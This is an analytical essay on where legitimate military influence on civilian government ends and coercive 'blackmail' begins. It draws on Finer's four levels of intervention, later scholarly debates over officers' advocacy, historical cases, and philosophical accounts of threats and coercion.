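# Where legitimate military influence ends and blackmail of civilian government begins

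## Finer's four levels of military intervention

Civilian supremacy is the principle that politically accountable civilians, not soldiers, settle the main policies of a state. Under this principle, the armed forces advise and argue, then carry out what the government decides, even when they think it foolish. But a state needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, and an army that strong can also turn on the state. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, took this to be the basic problem that theories of civilian control try to solve. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) stressed that the democratic norm giving civilians "the right to be wrong" also strains officers' professionalism.

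In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the British political scientist S. E. Finer ranked military intervention in four levels, from lowest to highest: influence, pressure or "blackmail", displacement, and supplantment. The line between legitimate advice and coercion falls between the first two. Generals can break civilian supremacy without a coup by letting a cabinet know what they will do if it refuses them. Such threats can be hard to tell from advice, because generals have a duty to tell cabinets unwelcome things, and an honest forecast of defeat may frighten ministers as much as any threat.

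### Why armies can threaten governments

Samuel Finer (1915–1993), the son of Romanian immigrants in Islington, served six years in the Royal Signals and held chairs at Keele, Manchester and Oxford. The Independent's *Obituary* called him "one of the giants of post-war British political science". He was at Keele when the book came out, and said he wrote it for the general reader (p. ix).

Finer opens his book by noting that military revolts had succeeded in Burma, Argentina and Syria in March 1962 alone, and that by his reckoning all but 19 of the 51 states that existed by 1917 had since gone through a coup (pp. 1–3). He thought people still treated such events as lapses because they assumed, without much reflection, that armies naturally obey. Soldiers have the organisation and the guns, he argued, so instead of asking why they meddle in politics "we ought surely ask why they ever do otherwise"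 (p. 5). *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (1994), an article in the journal *Government and Opposition*, highlighted this reversal of the question when it described the book as long since a classic.

Chapter 2 sets out three advantages that armed forces have over any civilian body. The first is organisation, which includes central command, hierarchy, discipline, a separate communications network, and an *esprit de corps* reinforced by barracks life and distinct customs (pp. 7–10). Churches, firms and bureaucracies may have all of these to some degree, but their members, unlike soldiers, are free to leave. The second is symbolic status. Many publics associate soldiers with courage, self-denial and patriotism, though this varies (Egyptians despised the military profession before 1952, while its prestige in Germany and Japan was enormous until 1945). The third is a near-monopoly of effective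 weapons.

Finer sets two weaknesses against these strengths (chapter 3). The first is that soldiers cannot administer a complicated economy alone. Even in occupied Germany after 1945, with a compliant population, the Allied armies had to bring in large numbers of civilian specialists. The second is that soldiers lack a title to rule. Finer explains this with a village schoolmaster who has only physical force to get children into class (p. 19). He would spend his days rounding them up and never teach, whereas a schoolmaster whose authority the children accept hardly needs force. A government that rests on force has the same problem. It also has a worse one, because it invites anyone with more force to try to overthrow it. Iraq, for example, had six coups between 1936 and 1941.

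The difficulty of ruling does not fully explain why so many armies obey civilian governments. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professionalism keeps officers out of politics. Finer replied that the German and Japanese officer corps were highly professional and intervened anyway (p. 25). He also argued that professionalism can itself bring officers into conflict with ministers. Officers may see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government of the day, think that nobody else is competent to judge the size and equipment of the forces, or resent orders to police their own countrymen (pp. 25–27). His example of the first attitude is General Douglas MacArthur, who in 1952 called it a dangerous idea that soldiers owe their primary loyalty to those who "temporarily exercise the authority of the Executive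 Branch". Finer thought MacArthur's own view was dangerous, because officers who separate the nation from its government start to form a private version of the national interest and can easily go on to impose it. On Finer's account, a belief in civilian supremacy for its own sake is what restrains an army.

### The four levels

Chapter 4 defines military intervention as a "constrained substitution", in which the armed forces replace the policies or the members of the lawful civilian government with their own (p. 23). The substitution is "constrained" because the army forces it on the civilians, either by acting against the government's wishes or by refusing to act when the government calls on it. Chapter 7 grades intervention by how far the army pushes it (pp. 86–87).

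Influence is the attempt to convince the government by appealing to its reason or emotions, without attaching a sanction. (Throughout, "sanction" means a penalty that the speaker will choose to impose if the government does not comply.) Finer regards influence as constitutional and legitimate. The military are in the same position as any civil department, although their advice may carry more weight, and may sometimes override all other considerations, because rejecting it is riskier. Lord Wolseley, the Victorian field marshal, used influence in this sense when he criticised British governments and contested their policies while accepting that they had the last word (p. 30).

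At the second level, pressure or blackmail, the military try to sway the government by threatening a sanction. Blackmail in this sense need not involve secrets or money. In Greece in 1936, for example, army officers threatened to revolt if anyone formed a government that depended on communist support (p. 150). The level ranges from hints and actions that are only just constitutional to open threats of a coup. Finer places the Curragh incident of 1914 at the mild end, when British cavalry officers in Ireland chose to resign over the prospect of marching against Ulster.

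In displacement, the military uses violence or the threat of it to replace one set of civilian rulers with another, but the civilian regime survives. Brazil in 1955 is an example. Some officers wanted to stop the elected president, Juscelino Kubitschek, from taking office, and the acting president refused to move against their leader. General Lott, the minister of war, then seized Rio de Janeiro and deposed the acting president. The two houses of parliament chose a civilian replacement, who held the post until Kubitschek took office (pp. 37–38). Lott acted to protect an election result, but his intervention still counts as displacement because the scale grades what an army does to a government, regardless of whether it had a good reason.

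In supplantment, the military replaces civilian rule with its own. General Ne Win did this in Burma in March 1962, when he deposed the government and ruled directly (p. 1).

On the two lower levels, the army works on and through the civilian authorities and is "at most, a puppet-master" (p. 87), while on the upper two it removes those authorities.

### Six methods

The levels describe how far an army goes. Chapter 10 lists six means of intervention (p. 140). Jay Stanley notes in his introduction to the later Transaction edition that these do not correspond neatly to the levels. The table combines Stanley's account of the scheme with the examples in Finer's chapter.

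| Method | Levels it serves |
|---|---|
| The normal constitutional channels | Influence |
| Collusion or competition with civilian authorities | Influence, shading into blackmail |
| Intimidation of the civilian authorities | Blackmail |
| Threats of non-cooperation or violence | Blackmail; displacement or supplantment if the government falls |
| Failure to defend the authorities from violence | Displacement and supplantment, sometimes blackmail |
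| Violence against the authorities | Displacement and supplantment, sometimes blackmail |

The second row, "collusion or competition", causes most of the difficulty. It covers officers who work with or against politicians, parties and the press. In the 1930s the Japanese army published millions of pamphlets, sent lecturers to factories and village halls, and acted in nearly every respect like a political party, except that it put up no candidates (p. 146). Finer says that one may regard this as influence or as blackmail "according to taste" (p. 148). This is surprising in a classification, because Finer himself considers influence legitimate and blackmail illegitimate.

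Finer is firmer about the third and fourth methods. With intimidation by violence and by threats, he writes, "we are quite certainly at the level of blackmail" (p. 148). Stanley reads the scheme less strictly, as allowing intimidation and threats at the level of influence too, though he thinks they belong more naturally to blackmail.

Even so, not all of Finer's cases of intimidation fit the definition on p. 86, which covers only telling a cabinet that it must do as the military asks or suffer the consequences. In Syria between 1955 and 1957, the head of army intelligence, Lieutenant-Colonel Serraj, used conspiracy trials to break the opponents of the Ba'ath party, which he favoured (pp. 148–150). The trials frightened politicians and drove some of them abroad, but Serraj was destroying his opponents outright rather than threatening a cabinet to make it comply.

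### Political culture as a limit

Finer argues that how far an army intervenes depends mostly on its society's level of political culture, or how strongly the public is attached to its civil institutions. He assesses it with three questions (pp. 87–88). Does the public broadly approve of the procedures for transferring power and consider any other route illegitimate? Does it agree on who or what holds sovereign authority? Is the politically active public large and well organised into churches, firms, unions and parties?

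The answers sort countries into four orders (pp. 88–89). Countries that meet all three conditions, such as Britain, the United States and the Scandinavian countries, have a "mature" political culture, and an army there could not get public sanction to rule at all. In countries of "developed" political culture (Germany from the Empire to Hitler's accession, interwar Japan, France from the Third Republic onwards and the Soviet Union), the public is well organised but disputes who should rule or how power should change hands. It would still resist military rule. Countries of "low" political culture (Turkey, Argentina, Egypt, Pakistan) have a narrow, weakly organised public and disputed institutions, and the public might either accept or resist military rule. In countries of "minimal" political culture, such as Haiti or Paraguay, so few people are politically active that a government can ignore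 public opinion. Displacement and supplantment are common in the low order (p. 110), whereas armies in the developed order typically stop at influence and blackmail.

The two weaknesses explain why. An army can take the ministries in a morning, but it then needs civil servants, railwaymen and bankers to come to work, and in a well-organised society they can refuse. Finer gives three cases.

In March 1920 General Lüttwitz marched on Berlin and installed a former civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, in the Chancellery. The government fled and called a general strike, which cut off the capital's light, communications and food. No party leader joined Kapp, and he left for Finland after five days (pp. 93–94). In Tokyo in February 1936 mutinous troops murdered several senior statesmen and held the centre of the city for four days, but nobody influential joined them, the Emperor declared the affair a mutiny,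 and they surrendered (p. 92). In April 1961 four French generals took Algiers within hours. Ten million workers in France struck for an hour in protest, conscripts listened to President de Gaulle on their transistor radios and grew restive, and the revolt collapsed within days (pp. 96–98).

The German and Japanese armies then returned to working behind the scenes, which matters more for the lower half of the scale. Both gained a great deal from it. By 1940 the Japanese faction that preferred to control the state from within had seen the parties dissolved and final decisions pass to a military-dominated committee.

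The French case is the best evidence for the theory because it allows a comparison between two revolts involving the same army in Algeria. In May 1958 the army helped bring down a government in Paris. Civilians began that revolt, and de Gaulle then offered himself as an alternative whom much of the public would accept. In 1961 no civilians of any importance joined. The army had much the same means of force both times, and the difference in civilian support explains much of the difference in outcome, though de Gaulle's own standing, first as the army's candidate and then as its opponent, explains some of it too.

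But May 1958 also fits the scheme poorly. A threat of violence replaced one civilian government with another, which is displacement by Finer's definition (p. 87), yet he treats it as blackmail (pp. 98–99, 150). He similarly writes of blackmail in the Soviet Union "aimed at ejecting the ruling group" (p. 99). So the rule that armies in developed countries go no further than blackmail holds partly because of how he classifies the cases. The argument also risks circularity, since the most readily available sign that the public had little attachment to its institutions is a coup that meets no resistance. Finer concedes that the classification is always provisional, and that public opinion can become organised quickly once a dictator dies, as it did in Venezuela after 1935 (pp. 137–138).

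The weaker claim, that organised civilian resistance makes open military rule difficult, holds despite these objections. It implies that the stronger a country's civil institutions are, the less an army can hope to gain by force. Any contest between soldiers and ministers is then more likely to take place near the boundary between the two lower levels, influence and blackmail, where Finer's text is least consistent.

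### Is influence intervention at all?

As written, Finer's statements about whether influence counts as intervention contradict each other. Chapter 7 lists influence as the first of four levels of intervention, and chapter 10 opens by repeating the list (p. 140). But on the next page Finer writes that the armed forces have both a right and a duty to try to win the government over to their view, and that such persuasion "cannot be regarded as 'intervention'" (p. 141). He repeats that intervention means the military impose their policy or their persons on the civilian government.

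Finer lists influence as a level of intervention, but on page 86 he defines it as an appeal to reason or emotion and calls it entirely consistent with civilian supremacy. This definition rules out making influence fit the list by reading it as something stronger than persuasion, such as a press campaign by officers. It is more natural to follow the definition and treat influence as the ordinary condition from which intervention departs, which makes blackmail the first level of intervention.

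Influence differs from blackmail in kind, because a government that has been persuaded has still made its own decision. Finer introduces the levels by saying that a general who works behind the scenes differs from a military dictator only in degree (p. 86), which may be true of the levels from blackmail upwards.

The threat of a sanction separates influence from blackmail. Finer himself writes that influence comes close to blackmail "as soon as the military advisers threaten to apply some sanction" should the government not follow their advice. The outcome does not determine the level. Advice that wins every time is still influence, which Finer says may be overriding, and a threat that the cabinet resists is still attempted blackmail. Constitutionality does not determine the level either, because he counts some barely constitutional acts as blackmail.

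He then asks "what kind of sanction constitutes 'pressure' or 'blackmail'?" (p. 141). He takes it as agreed that threatening physical force or disobedience is unconstitutional in any circumstances, and that a view backed by such a threat is blackmail. The case is harder when an officer threatens only to cause political difficulties by rousing the legislature or the public against the government, perhaps bringing it down. Finer suggests looking at the "normal channels", the routes by which a given constitution lets officers take part in making policy, and asking how far the officer has gone outside them. But he calls the line tenuous, and he leaves open whether those channels include mobilising a parliament or a public against the government.

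## Advice, advocacy and lobbying by officers

Officers can sway a government without threatening it by briefing a minister, pressing for one plan over another, answering a legislature's questions, writing for a newspaper or leaking a document. All of this is influence under Finer's definition, as long as officers attach no sanction to it. Scholars disagree about which of these actions are proper, even about briefing a minister.

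### Who quantifies the risk and who judges it

In his 1996 article, Feaver wrote, "The military quantifies the risk, the civilian judges it." Officers can say what level of armaments would give the country a certain probability of defending itself, but only civilians can say what probability society is willing to pay for. Officers can also describe the threat from an enemy, but civilians decide whether to feel threatened.

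The division rests on the authority of civilians, who may well judge badly. In an article that the National Defense University assigns to senior American officers, Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn (2021) write that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong" because voters choose them and can remove them. Before a decision, officers have to tell these leaders what they need to hear, welcome or not. They then have to carry out any legal order, even one that runs more risk than the officers think wise. Even when officers are sure an option is bad, civilians who favour it have a right to see a workable version, if only to find out why it is bad.

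In practice, officers can hide a policy judgement in an estimate. If a president asks how many troops an intervention would need, a general who thinks it is a mistake may end the discussion with a high enough figure. According to *Risk Friction* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, civilian leaders of both parties had often accused commanders over the previous 25 years of inflating force requirements to make operations the commanders disliked look too costly. Critics of the 2009 review of Afghanistan strategy had a similar complaint about its range of options. The commanders may only have been cautious, and a civilian can rarely tell. Feaver's division therefore depends on honest officers, because the civilians who judge the risk have few other ways to measure it.

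Even honest advice can sound like pressure if officers word it badly. Recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officers, have said that part of their job is to provide "best military advice". Feaver and Kohn think the phrase backfires. Professionals always offer their best opinion, so civilians take "best" to mean that only one choice is acceptable, and they wonder what will happen if they pick another. If they reject the advice and it leaks, their critics can use it against them. The phrase also hides disagreement among officers. In 2006 some distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it, and both groups could have claimed to be giving the best advice. But if a chairman has no penalty in mind, advice that makes civilians uneasy is at worst clumsy, not a threat.

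Feaver and Kohn's rule is that officers should speak up, by disagreeing candidly and in private within the chain of command, but not speak out, by going to the press or to influential people the press listens to. Congress makes the rule harder to follow. Before confirming senior officers, its committees have them promise under oath to give their personal professional opinions when asked. An officer who then answers honestly has done nothing wrong, though the White House may see the answer as insubordination. Feaver and Kohn think testimony can come close to insubordination if the officer uses the hearing to champion the military's view against the president's decision.

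Officers can also be blamed for the opposite fault. In August 2026 The Contrarian, a commentary site, held General Dan Caine, the current chairman, partly responsible for the results of a policy President Trump had chosen, because the chairman's role is to give his judgement of feasibility, costs and risks.

### Fissell's case against advocacy

Feaver's division leaves open whether officers who have quantified a risk may argue for a course of action. In *The Ethics of Military Influence on Politics* (2026), the law professor Brenner Fissell thinks they usually may not.

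He first sets aside the standard advice that officers should be "apolitical". Nobody disputes that they should avoid party politics, but the word gives little guidance beyond that, because nearly everything that reaches a senior officer is political. He calls a decision political if it involves a contestable choice among values, such as how to divide scarce resources or how much risk to bear. In his example, how much fuel a unit needs to move from one place to another is a technical question, but for a large enough force the answer involves trade-offs with other things the country could do.

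His next premise is that a military career makes people experts in tactics, organisation and weapons, but not in whether a war is worth the deaths it will cause. There may be no experts on questions like that.

The third premise comes from democratic theory. Citizens have a right to influence government decisions because those decisions affect them, which the political scientist Robert Dahl called the principle of affected interests. Officials have this right as citizens but not as officials, because an agency is part of the government that citizens are entitled to influence. Fissell thinks the armed forces have an even weaker claim than other agencies. They are organized around command, hierarchy and collectivism, and generals who have spent their adult lives under those principles will probably apply them when they advise on policy. The public also venerates soldiers for their courage and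 selflessness, so civilians may defer to them on policy even though neither quality makes anyone right about it.

Two considerations, however, favor giving the military a hearing. Civilians need its expertise, and military policy can get soldiers killed. Fissell thinks the risk of death gives the armed forces a claim to be heard that workplace-safety inspectors lack, since inspectors only have to change some routines when the law changes.

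On balance, these premises support a presumption against political advocacy by officers, but not a ban. Officers may give information and advice on any question, and may argue for a position on technical matters. They should argue for a position on a political question only if doing so advances liberal or democratic values, and they must do it in a liberal and democratic manner, by offering evidence that everyone can examine and exchanging reasons with the civilians.

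This is stricter than it looks, because if nearly every question at the top is political, a chief of staff has hardly anything left to argue about. Advising is also hard to separate from advocating when a president asks a general, "What would you do?", since anyone who answers has taken a position. Fissell could reply that answering a question differs from pressing a point. That seems right, but it makes advocacy depend more on initiative and persistence than on what the officer says.

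The presumption is too strict by Finer's standard, because he treats persuasion as part of an officer's duty and allows appeals to emotion. A general who argues passionately in a cabinet meeting for a bigger army may break Fissell's norm, but Finer would consider this constitutional.

### Who decides that a cause is democratic?

Fissell defends his exception by comparing it to an admission against interest. People expect generals to argue for military values, so a general who argues for liberal ones deserves less suspicion. But Fissell does not say who decides whether a cause qualifies. Officers have to decide for themselves, because they speak before anyone else can review the question.

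Officers who want power can usually cite a democratic cause, and sometimes their complaints are accurate. In Thailand, General Sarit claimed that an election had been fraudulent, and Finer confirms that it was grossly irregular (p. 136). Sarit overthrew the government in 1957, and the following year he abrogated the constitution and declared himself absolute ruler. Fissell's condition about manner would rule out a coup, but it would not have ruled out Sarit's complaint about the election if he had stopped there.

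The exception also gives odd results in ordinary politics. In 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed President Clinton's plan to let gay and lesbian Americans serve openly. In 2010 Admiral Mike Mullen, who then held the same post, told a Senate committee that they should be allowed to serve openly. Fissell's exception would probably cover Mullen but not Powell. Yet Powell's defenders could have argued that his position was the democratic one, because Congress agreed with him and wrote the restriction into law that year. Liberal values and majority decisions conflict fairly often, and an exception for both gives an officer no way to choose between them.

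A narrower exception would be easier to defend. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, has published the argument that armed forces may publicly declare themselves non-partisan and loyal to the constitution when a president tries to drag them into politics, as Jair Bolsonaro did in Brazil. Officers who do this are talking about their own conduct, so they do not have to judge which policies serve democracy, although they do have to decide when a president has gone too far.

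Rasmussen and Kwan (2026) argue in *Who Checks the President?* that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military, should check contentious policies. This is a stronger objection to Fissell's exception, which lets officers campaign over policy, than to a promise to stay out of politics.

### A stricter rule and a looser one

Fissell judges case by case, an approach the political scientist Risa Brooks had rejected in a 2009 chapter, *Militaries and Political Activity in Democracies*. Brooks accepted that political activity by officers can supply expertise, may encourage innovation and can raise the alarm as whistleblowing does. But she argued that officers choose subjectively which values to promote, that their prestige makes them "a particularly loud and clear voice", and that speaking out weakens their deference to accountable civilians. She preferred an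 across-the-board rule against political activity because officers could not know in advance when they may speak if the rule depended on context. She acknowledged that, under such a ban, the state will sometimes adopt worse strategies and miss opportunities to improve its forces. Fissell replies that norms between soldiers and civilians are hardly ever clear rules.

Brooks's rule at least spares officers from deciding which causes are democratic, but it may lead them to stop thinking about politics as well as talking about it. In a later article, *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Brooks criticised Huntington on similar grounds. Huntington's version of the apolitical ideal bars officers from public advocacy and even from considering how political factors affect a strategy. Brooks wanted officers to understand politics well enough to tell partisan behaviour from the political engagement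 that strategy requires.

In *The Virtues of Military Politics* (2021), Damon Coletta and Thomas Crosbie defend political advocacy by officers in some circumstances. They draw on Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, and on Machiavelli's *virtù*, roughly the skill and nerve to act effectively in politics. In *Military Politics*, Crosbie calls the traditional aim of keeping officers out of politics "not only unrealistic but undesirable".

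In *Beyond the Neutral Card*, Crosbie and Klitmøller argue that officers cannot be neutral and should learn to use their influence well. Their example is from June 2020, when President Trump told General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to join him on a short walk, which ended at Lafayette Square, near the White House. Milley went along, and the walk turned out to be for a partisan photograph. A week later he said that his presence had created a perception of the military involved in domestic politics. He had tried to be neutral by doing as the president told him, but this made him look like a supporter. Crosbie and Klitmøller also cite research by David Pion-Berlin and Andrew Ivey, who found that military dissent in Latin America had checked some corrupt behaviour by civilian leaders without gaining the armed forces new powers.

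Crosbie and Klitmøller are right that silence and obedience have political effects, but that does not make every way of influencing a president legitimate for an officer. Their list of things Milley might have considered includes advising, advocating, building a coalition against the president's directive and "pressuring the president", and they leave the officer to judge which of these is appropriate. If pressuring includes threatening a sanction, the list covers both Finer's first level and his second. Crosbie and Klitmøller admit that unethical officers could learn improper methods from them, but they accept that risk because they think it would be worse to leave ethical officers without guidance.

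### Finer's tests for public campaigning

These writers disagree about how much persuasion a democracy should accept from its soldiers. Finer is more concerned with where persuasion ends, and he finds this hardest to settle when officers take their case to legislators, newspapers or the public. He considers whether the officers have stayed within their country's normal channels, and whether they are campaigning about professional matters or for a general political programme (pp. 141–146).

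The United States is Finer's main example of these channels. Its constitution divides power between the president and Congress, whose committees can hold hearings on defence. A service that loses an argument with the secretary of defense can therefore appeal to a committee, and according to Finer no service will consider a compromise until it has tried (p. 143). Committees ask officers for their personal views, and the services sometimes prompt friendly members to ask leading questions. Groups in Congress can then lobby the administration, some out of disinterested concern and some under a service's influence. Huntington, whom Finer cites, listed three types of this lobbying: pressing for particular weapons, protecting the budgets of favourite forces and investigating strategy. Finer quotes a description of the system as "legalized insubordination".

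He nevertheless classed the services' own lobbying as influence (p. 144). The American system of government pushes every interested group, civilian or military, to seek publicity and allies, and the public defends this because it believes it has a right to know. In Britain, however, the cabinet answers to Parliament, and service chiefs who lobby its members breach constitutional convention.

Finer also argues that the lobbying is mostly noise, with each service trying to be heard above the others. He leans towards the historian Michael Howard's view that civilians kept control of military policy through the budget. This is some reassurance about civilian control, but a poor reason for calling the lobbying influence rather than blackmail, since a threat that fails is still a threat. The constitutional argument for calling it influence is much better.

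Finer objects to one form of advocacy by officers even in the United States. Some officers had used a 1958 National Security Council directive as an opening to spread propaganda against leading Americans and the government itself through lectures, anti-communism courses and the indoctrination of their own troops. He sees "no excuse whatsoever" for this abuse of public position and public money (pp. 142–144).

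The subject-matter test separates quarrels over ships and budgets from campaigns like the Japanese army's in the 1930s, which promoted expansion abroad and a controlled economy at home. The distinction is sensible at the extremes, but Fissell's point about fuel complicates the cases in between, because a large enough professional question becomes a political one.

### The admirals, Powell and the Admiralty

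In the admirals' revolt of 1949, senior American naval officers publicly challenged the government's defense policy. In April Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, canceled the navy's new aircraft carrier, the *United States*, days after construction began, while the air force went on buying the B-36, a long-range bomber for atomic war. An anonymous dossier, later traced to a civilian official in the navy department, alleged corruption in the purchase of the bomber. Captain John Crommelin gave the press confidential letters in which admirals complained about defense policy. In October senior admirals told the House Armed Services Committee that the country was relying too heavily on the B-36. The navy secretary then removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, who had testified in their support.

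Finer mentions the revolt only in passing (p. 143), but his tests help to analyse it. The admirals who testified used a channel that the constitution provides, while Crommelin and the man who wrote the dossier went outside it. The choice between carriers and bombers looks like a professional question, but it also determined how the country would fight a nuclear war. Some officers also attacked the bombing of cities as immoral, which is clearly a judgement about values.

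Yet nobody in the navy threatened to disobey. In a discussion for Lawfare, Kori Schake, a scholar of civil-military relations, offered two tests of civilian control: whether the president can fire any officer, and whether the military will carry out policies it has advised against. The navy of 1949 passed both, because Denfeld left and the carrier stayed cancelled.

Colin Powell's campaign over Bosnia is harder to classify. In late September 1992, Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued against limited air strikes in an interview with the *New York Times*, and on 8 October the paper published his article "Why Generals Get Nervous". He wanted leaders to match force to clear political objectives, and distrusted experts who thought a little surgical bombing would be enough. President George H. W. Bush was also reluctant to intervene, so Powell was hardly defying his own government.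 But an election was a few weeks away, and Bill Clinton, the challenger, had called for a tougher policy.

Americans expect their officials to talk to newspapers, so Powell had not gone as far outside normal channels as a British chief of staff would have by doing the same. But a chairman's legal role is to advise the president and other senior officials, and an article in a national newspaper counts as speaking out under Feaver and Kohn's rule. His subject was also only partly military. Officers are well placed to say whether limited bombing would work, but it was for civilians to judge whether Bosnia was worth American lives. Fissell's exception does not settle the case, because Powell could say he was restraining the use of force, while his opponents could say the liberal cause was to stop the killing in Bosnia.

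Powell's standing gave his article more weight. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* traces part of the civilians' weakness under Clinton to the powerful chairmanship that Congress created in 1986 and to Powell's popularity and political skill in the post. But his popularity was not itself a sanction, and he did not threaten one if the government rejected his argument. The article would have been part of a blackmail attempt if he had told the president that he would publish it unless the government ruled out air strikes.

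Finer conflates these two issues in his verdict on the Admiralty before the First World War. Lord Fisher, the navy's professional head (Finer calls him First Lord, which was the civilian minister's title), captured the Navy League, a powerful pressure group. He also lobbied members of Parliament and cultivated friendly journalists. Admiral Beresford's faction, known as the Syndicate of Discontent, fought back with its own newspapers and with allies in the Conservative opposition, and its supporters left the Navy League to form a rival (p. 145). Both sides were campaigning on professional matters, but outside normal channels.

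Finer writes that Fisher and Beresford's methods were techniques of influence if one stresses the legislature's right to information, but efforts at blackmail if one stresses the duty of serving officers to obey their superiors (p. 145). He does not choose between these readings, and both concern whether the officers behaved properly. Leaking to a journalist may be a serious breach of duty, but it does not threaten the cabinet unless the officer uses the prospect of further leaks to extract a concession. By Finer's own definition of blackmail (p. 86), Fisher and Beresford may therefore have been guilty of indiscipline but not of blackmail.

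Conduct can therefore be improper without being coercive. The reverse happened in Japan, where the army coerced a prime minister by using a power that the constitutional system gave it. Japanese law and conventions required the ministers of war and of the navy to be serving officers, so the army could block a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister. In 1936 Hirota Koki could form a government only after the army's nominee had approved every member of it (pp. 146–147).

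## How a threat differs from advice and from a warning

The Japanese army could have said that, in its treatment of Hirota, it was only choosing which cabinets its officers would join. To explain why this was still coercion requires an account of threats that does not depend on whether the threatened act is lawful. Philosophers have been working on such accounts since the late 1960s, but they have mostly considered robbers, employers and slave owners rather than generals.

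### What advice changes and what a threat changes

Suppose a cabinet is considering a military operation worth +20 to the country if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. Dropping the operation is worth 0. The ministers put the chance of success at 0.7, so going ahead is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

A chief of staff who dislikes the operation could show the ministers evidence that the enemy is stronger than they thought. If this convinces them that the chance of success is only 0.3, the operation is worth 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1, and they drop it. The chief of staff could instead tell them that the army will impose a sanction that lowers their payoff by 30 if they go ahead. The chance of success is still 0.7, but if the ministers think the army will carry out the threat with probability *p*, going ahead is worth 11 − 30*p*. They drop the operation once *p* exceeds 11/30, or about 0.37.

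| Situation | Chance of success | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.7 | 11 |
| After the advice | 0.3 | −1 |
| After a threat with *p* = 0.2 | 0.7 | 5 |
| After a threat with *p* = 0.4 | 0.7 | −1 |

The advice and the more credible threat both bring the value down to −1. But after the advice the ministers think the operation is a bad idea, while after the threat they think it is as good as before and would go ahead if they had a more obedient army. They also have to judge the two statements differently. According to *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates*, the political theorist Jon Elster judges arguments by their validity, and threats and promises by their credibility.

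The threshold falls as the sanction becomes more severe. A sanction with a harm of 110 works once *p* exceeds 0.1, and one with a harm of 1,100, which might represent a coup, works at just over 0.01. A cabinet can therefore think a coup very unlikely and still give way. But the threat works only if obeying makes the ministers safer. If they expect the army to impose the sanction with probability *q* even after they drop the operation, they have a reason to give way only if *p* − *q* exceeds 0.37. If the army seems bound to revolt whatever the cabinet does, the threat gives ministers no reason to obey.

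A chief of staff might also lie about the chance of success, as some civilians suspected American commanders of doing when they asked for very large forces. If ministers dropped a good policy as a result, they would have been deceived rather than coerced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* similarly notes that a false "warning" arguably violates a person's autonomy but seems different from coercing them.

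A threat and a true warning can produce the same arithmetic, however. Suppose the chief of staff says that the operation has a 0.4 chance of provoking a neighbouring country into an embargo that would cause a loss of 30. Going ahead is again worth −1, although nobody in the army has threatened anything. The two cases differ in who would cause the loss, and why.

### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms for most later work on the subject. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls this tradition the "pressure" approach, because it identifies coercion with the pressure that one agent can put on another's will through threats. A university handout on the essay, *Coercion* (2026), sets out the seven conditions that Nozick arrived at. Applied to officers and a cabinet, they say that the officers coerce the cabinet into not doing A if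 and only if:

1. The officers threaten to bring about some consequence if the cabinet does A, and know that they are threatening this.
2. The threatened consequence makes A substantially less attractive to the cabinet.
3. Part of the officers' reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A less attractive to the cabinet.
4. The cabinet does not do A.
5. Part of the cabinet's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
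6. The cabinet knows that the officers have threatened it.
7. Doing A and suffering the consequence would leave the cabinet worse off than not doing A.

Nozick added several of these conditions to deal with odd cases. The fifth excludes someone who understands a threat but complies only to avoid upsetting the person who made it. The sixth deals with a gunman who says "One more step, and you are dead" to a listener who thinks he is pointing out a loose rock overhead. The listener stops to avoid the rock, so the gunman has not coerced him. The seventh covers a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the other person says another word. Speaking would then be pointless, but the speaker would be no worse off than if he had stayed silent.

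Under the fourth and fifth conditions, a threat must succeed to count as coercion, so a cabinet that defies one has faced only an attempt at coercion. Most philosophers agree with Nozick about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some use "coerciveness" for a quality that the attempt has whether or not it works. Finer needs this second notion because his scale grades the conduct of officers. Accounts in Nozick's tradition instead explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes, which is why *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls them "coercee-focused".

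Nozick also leaves out direct force, which earlier writers had usually treated as the central kind of coercion. On his account, Colonel Serraj did not coerce the Syrian politicians he put on trial, because he made them no proposal they could accept or refuse. He probably did coerce them on Anderson's account, which ties coercion to the power to enforce one's decisions about what other people do, through force, violence or the threat of either. Finer seems to have had this older, broader idea in mind when he listed Serraj's trials as blackmail.

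### Is cooperation the army's to withhold?

A threat proposes to make someone worse off, but it has the same form as an offer. In both, the speaker will do one thing if the listener does another, and not otherwise. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing the outcome the listener likes less with a baseline, which is what the listener could expect, or was entitled to, without the proposal. A robber who will hurt a woman for keeping her purse is threatening her, because she could normally expect to keep it and walk home unharmed. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only for money is making an offer, because people do not normally receive free holidays.

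Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what they have a right to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, because refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but it is a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

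Armies that intervene often can put their governments in a similar position. Suppose the garrisons have already brought down several cabinets, and the generals tell a new prime minister that they will defend him if he raises their pay. He already expected them to defend him only if he paid, so by the predictive baseline they are making him an offer. By the same reasoning, the more often an army has extorted concessions, the less its demands count as threats. This is absurd, so the baseline for armies has to include what they are obliged to do.

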